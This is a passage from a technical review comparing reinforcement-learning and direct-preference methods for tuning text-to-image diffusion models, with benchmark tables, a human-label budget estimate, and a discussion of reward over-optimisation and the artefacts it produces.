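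Training moves the model towards images with $r=1$ and equally strongly away from images with $r=0$, while images with $r=0.5$ have no effect. Rejected images are essential, because training only on good ones led to collapse.

DiffusionNFT raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 updates, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The starting score is low because Zheng and colleagues turned off guidance, which also halves the compute needed for generation. Across four tasks, they found training to be 3 to 25 times as efficient as with Flow-GRPO. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends DiffusionNFT to generators that predict an average direction over a longer stretch of the path.

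DiffusionNFT also narrows the technical gap between reinforcement learning and direct methods. Its loss needs only finished images and a number for each, so a person's good/bad ratings could in principle supply $r$ directly. Zheng and colleagues used automatic rewards, and it is unclear how many human ratings the method would need.

### A scorer and new images are separate choices

Chen and colleagues' direct methods and Flow-GRPO used the same generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the same benchmark, DrawBench, so their gains can be compared. Chen and colleagues ran the tests in the first two rows, and Liu and colleagues ran the test in the third.

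| Training | PickScore | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO on 851,000 human-labelled pairs | +0.28 | +0.18 | +0.17 | −0.13 |
| 512 pairs made from photographs | +0.38 | +0.29 | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Flow-GRPO with PickScore as the reward | +1.19 | +0.41 | +0.33 | +0.15 |

Flow-GRPO's PickScore gain is circular, but it also leads on ImageReward and UnifiedReward, which it didn't train on. That doesn't establish that its advantage comes from having a reward model. Diffusion-DPO learned from old images by other generators, while Flow-GRPO judged and learned from its own new ones. The source of the judgements and the source of the images can vary independently:

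| | Images collected beforehand | New images from the model in training |
|---|---|---|
| People judge | Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic | D3PO on hands |
| A scorer judges | Reward-weighted fine-tuning; DPO on scorer-labelled pairs | DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO; online DPO with a scorer |

Fan and colleagues explain why new images might matter even when the scorer stays the same. Reward-weighted fine-tuning imitates the better images in a fixed set from the original model, so it can only increase the frequency of images that model already produced. Online training avoids this limit because new images improve coverage, whether a person or a network judges them.

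The training loss is a third choice. When researchers compare DPO with GRPO and use the same scorer to rate the images for both, they test the loss and perhaps the value of new images, but not whether a developer can do without a reward model.

### D3PO with a labeller that never errs

Yang and colleagues ran the cleanest test of how much performance a method loses when it trains on comparisons alone. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for three computable goals: small files, large files and a high LAION aesthetic score. They trained D3PO only on which of two images scored higher, and DDPO, DPOK and reward-weighted fine-tuning on the scores themselves. Training ran for 400 epochs of 80 images each, and they repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

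D3PO nearly matched the methods that used the scores, so knowing how much smaller one file is than another evidently adds little to knowing which is smaller, at least over 32,000 images. GRPO also discards much of the rewards' scale, since it rescales them within each group.

But these labels had no noise, because the smaller file always won. People often disagree about images, and sometimes with themselves. Suppose a person picked the lower-scoring image 27% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for a score gap of 1. Right and wrong labels would partly cancel, leaving $0.73-0.27=0.46$ of the signal. Averaging out the remaining randomness would take roughly $1/0.46^2$, or 4.7, times as many comparisons. If each of the 32,000 images belonged to one pair, the experiment used 16,000 comparisons, and a person this inconsistent would have to make about 76,000. The experiment supports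 D3PO as an optimiser, but we can't tell from it how many human labels are enough.

### The same scorer with different training

He and colleagues compared SAIL with online DPO after one round of training on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both started from the model tuned on 50,000 human preference pairs and ranked newly generated images. SAIL ranked them by its own implicit reward, while online DPO used an aesthetic predictor.

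| Model | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the human seed set | 5.42 | 0.072 | 26.38 |
| SAIL, one round | 5.46 | 0.114 | 26.49 |
| Online DPO with the aesthetic predictor | 5.53 | 0.094 | 26.35 |

Online DPO scored higher on the quality it was trained for and lower on the other two. He et al. conclude that improving everything at once with a single reward model is difficult. However, the predictor was a weak baseline because it ignores the prompt, and PickScore or ImageReward would have made a fairer comparison. Both versions were also trained online with a learned scorer, so the result is better evidence about the choice of scorer than about doing without one.

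In an appendix, Liu and colleagues compared Flow-GRPO with fine-tuning on the best image of each group, reward-weighted fine-tuning, and DPO on the best and worst images of each group. All the methods used the same group size and reward. The offline versions trained only on images from the untuned model, while the online versions replaced the image-generating model with the current one every 40 updates. Flow-GRPO came first on both PickScore and GenEval, and online DPO came second.

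The last comparison isolates the value of new images, because only the source of the images changed. GRPO's lead over online DPO is harder to interpret, because the two methods generated equal numbers of images but didn't train on equal numbers. GRPO used all 24 images in each group, while DPO used only two. DPO might have done better if it had used more of the possible pairs.

Tan and colleagues found a different order when they tuned FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, as the reward. For offline training, they used HPSv2.1 to label 20,000 pairs of images generated by FLUX.1-dev. They report both PickScore and HPSv2.1 divided by 100.

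| Method | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | ImageReward | PickScore | CLIP | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, untuned | 0.312 | 1.089 | 0.226 | 0.388 | 3.520 |
| DDPO | 0.313 | 1.129 | 0.227 | 0.391 | 3.568 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.318 | 1.177 | 0.230 | 0.393 | 3.528 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.326 | 1.135 | 0.226 | 0.375 | 3.476 |
| D3PO | 0.338 | 1.185 | 0.227 | 0.379 | 3.507 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.353 | 1.155 | 0.226 | 0.361 | 3.379 |
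| MixGRPO | 0.361 | 1.201 | 0.222 | 0.346 | 3.401 |

DanceGRPO and MixGRPO, which are closely related to Flow-GRPO, raised the training reward most, but their images matched the prompts less well according to CLIP. Diffusion-DPO raised the reward only slightly and improved every other score. Its loss may better preserve the model's other abilities, or training may just have changed the model less. The GRPO runs used each method's official settings, so the methods may not have received equal amounts of training.

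Comparing D3PO with Flow-GRPO partly avoids this problem. D3PO raised the training reward more and still had higher ImageReward, CLIP and UnifiedReward scores, although its aesthetic score was lower. This result conflicts with the one in Liu and colleagues' appendix, so neither loss is clearly better when a scorer supplies the labels.

Tong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT*, controlled the conditions more tightly by training Janus-Pro with DPO and with GRPO on the same 5,600 prompts, with the same scorers and four images per prompt for each method. The training prompts were long, detailed descriptions from the T2I-CompBench benchmark. They used GenEval's short prompts to test whether the improvement carried over.

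| Scorer | T2I-CompBench, GRPO | T2I-CompBench, DPO | GenEval, GRPO | GenEval, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 38.6 | 38.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| HPS | 50.5 | 53.9 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| ImageReward | 49.8 | 55.7 | 79.3 | 77.7 |
| UnifiedReward | 48.0 | 53.9 | 81.0 | 80.0 |
| T2I-CompBench's own measures | 50.0 | 57.8 | 79.4 | 78.9 |

DPO outperformed GRPO by 3 to 8 points on prompts like those used in training, while GRPO did better by one or two points on prompts of the other kind. With HPS or ImageReward as the scorer, the DPO-tuned model scored slightly lower on GenEval than the untuned model. The largest drop was in counting, where DPO with ImageReward lowered the score from 54.4 to 43.4, while GRPO with the same scorer raised it to 62.5.

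DPO trained on a fixed set of images here and GRPO on new ones, so the test can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the images. When Tong and colleagues repeated DPO in several rounds with new images, performance on the training prompts improved further but eventually declined on others, so new images alone didn't fix the problem. Janus-Pro is also not a diffusion model. It generates an image piece by piece, as a language model writes text, so it can compute exactly the probabilities that Diffusion-DPO has to approximate.

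*dFlowGRPO* (2026) compares online DPO with GRPO over the course of training, using a generator that works with discrete codes. With PickScore as the reward and the same number of denoising steps, DPO improved faster at first but declined steadily after 700 updates. GRPO would therefore have looked better only in a long experiment, which may explain some of the disagreement between papers.

The most useful test of whether the reward model can be skipped would give both methods the same human labels. One diffusion model would be trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model fitted to 5,000 comparisons, and the other would be trained directly on those comparisons. Swamy and colleagues did something close to this for text summaries, but no published study appears to have done it for a diffusion model with human judges evaluating the final images. The nearest equivalent is HERO's test of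 its small learned reward against the raw marks, but it covers only one prompt.

### A label budget

ImageReward was trained on about 137,000 comparisons. The same number of human labels would cover 27 tasks at the 5,000 labels used in D3PO's hand experiment, or about 268 tasks at the 512 used in HERO. A developer with one narrow goal and no suitable scorer would therefore need far fewer labels if they trained on them directly, but one who expects hundreds of goals might do better to build a reward model and reuse it.

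This sum overstates the labelling a reward model requires in some ways. Anyone can download ImageReward, so a developer whose goal is to match general taste needs no new labels. A new reward model could also be trained on about 15,000 comparisons with a small loss of accuracy, and that many labels would cover only 3 tasks at 5,000 each or about 30 at 512. The labels also involve different work, because the smaller totals consist of quick good/bad marks rather than comparisons.

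ImageReward can score an image for any prompt, but its score may be wrong for a particular goal, as PickScore's was for HERO's train-window task. The 512 marks record only what one person wanted from one prompt.

Reuse also depends on how often the generator changes. D3PO's labels are for images from one model, so a new model would need new labels. If a company replaced its generator every year and tuned each one for five goals with 5,000 labels per goal, it would use 25,000 labels a year and exceed ImageReward's total in the sixth year. A reward model would remain useful for longer, but not indefinitely, since Tan and colleagues warn that existing ones struggle to judge the varied output of modern generators.

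Reinforcement learning would be hard to run with people in place of the scorer. Flow-GRPO took over 5,000 updates on GenEval. Even if each update used only one group of 24 images, people would have to judge over 120,000 images, and training would pause at each update until they finished.

### When the score rises and the images get worse

Liu and colleagues measured over-optimisation by training with and without the KL penalty. The last three columns are averages on DrawBench, whose prompts were not used in training.

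| Reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | | | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Written text | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Written text | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 |
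| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 |

If the reward depends only on whether an object detector finds four giraffes, training can make everything else about the images worse. The KL penalty prevented nearly all of this damage without reducing GenEval accuracy, though training took longer. Stopping early was not an adequate substitute because it left the model with a lower reward.

With PickScore as the reward, average scores were about as high without the penalty as with it. Without the penalty, however, the images converged on a single style, and different starting noises gave nearly identical results. The penalty preserved variety, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking still occurred for some prompts.

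Chen and colleagues found a narrower range of styles in Flow-GRPO's images. They attribute this to the reward models, which were trained on comparisons of generated images and pass on the preferences and flaws in that data. If so, changing the optimiser can reduce the problem but not remove it.

Tan and colleagues instead examined how the training images are generated. In DanceGRPO, every image in a group starts from the same noise, so all have nearly the same layout and differ mainly in detail. Subtracting the group's average reward cancels the effect of whatever the images share, so the model learns mainly from differences in detail. It learns to sharpen edges and add ornament more than to match the scene to the prompt.

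A vision-language model rated such artefacts on FLUX.1-dev images from 0 (none) to 5 (extreme). DanceGRPO raised the average rating from 0.66 to 2.04, and MixGRPO raised it to 2.21. Tan and colleagues' remedy, DGPO, gives the images in some groups different starting noises and keeps the model's predictions consistent from step to step. With DGPO, DanceGRPO's artefact rating fell to 1.26 and its CLIP score recovered from 0.361 to 0.384, while the training reward dropped only from 0.353 to 0.348. Much of the damage therefore came from the training procedure, not the scorer. The artefact rating with DGPO was still almost twice the untuned model's.

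D3PO's pairs also share their starting noise, so the same explanation may apply to it even though it has no reward model. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, D3PO lowered the CLIP score and Diffusion-DPO raised it. This result fits the explanation but doesn't test it, because the two methods differ in too many other ways.

### Failures without a reward model, and combining the two

Direct methods can still damage a model, even though they have no separate scorer to exploit. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's DeQA score fell after Diffusion-DPO, and Chen and colleagues found that preference training on Stable Diffusion 1.5 often improved one quality, such as smoothness, without making images more realistic overall.

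Some failures come from the DPO loss itself. Liu and colleagues found that online DPO could collapse when $\beta$ was too small. In *dFlowGRPO*'s experiment, PickScore, the training reward, fell after 700 updates. Reward hacking would have raised PickScore while the images got worse, so the decline looks like unstable training.

The two approaches fail in different ways, so combining them may help. Chen and colleagues took a Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium model tuned with Flow-GRPO and trained it further on their 512 photograph pairs. Every automatic score they used on DrawBench improved. Their example images also have more natural colours and lighting, and less of the uniform style that Flow-GRPO had introduced. The same training improved a Diffusion-DPO version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on every score, to about the level of SPO.

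This evidence is encouraging but limited. The scores are partly circular, as in Chen and colleagues' main results. Their human study covered the photograph-trained model but not the combined one, so people have not yet compared the combined model with Flow-GRPO alone.
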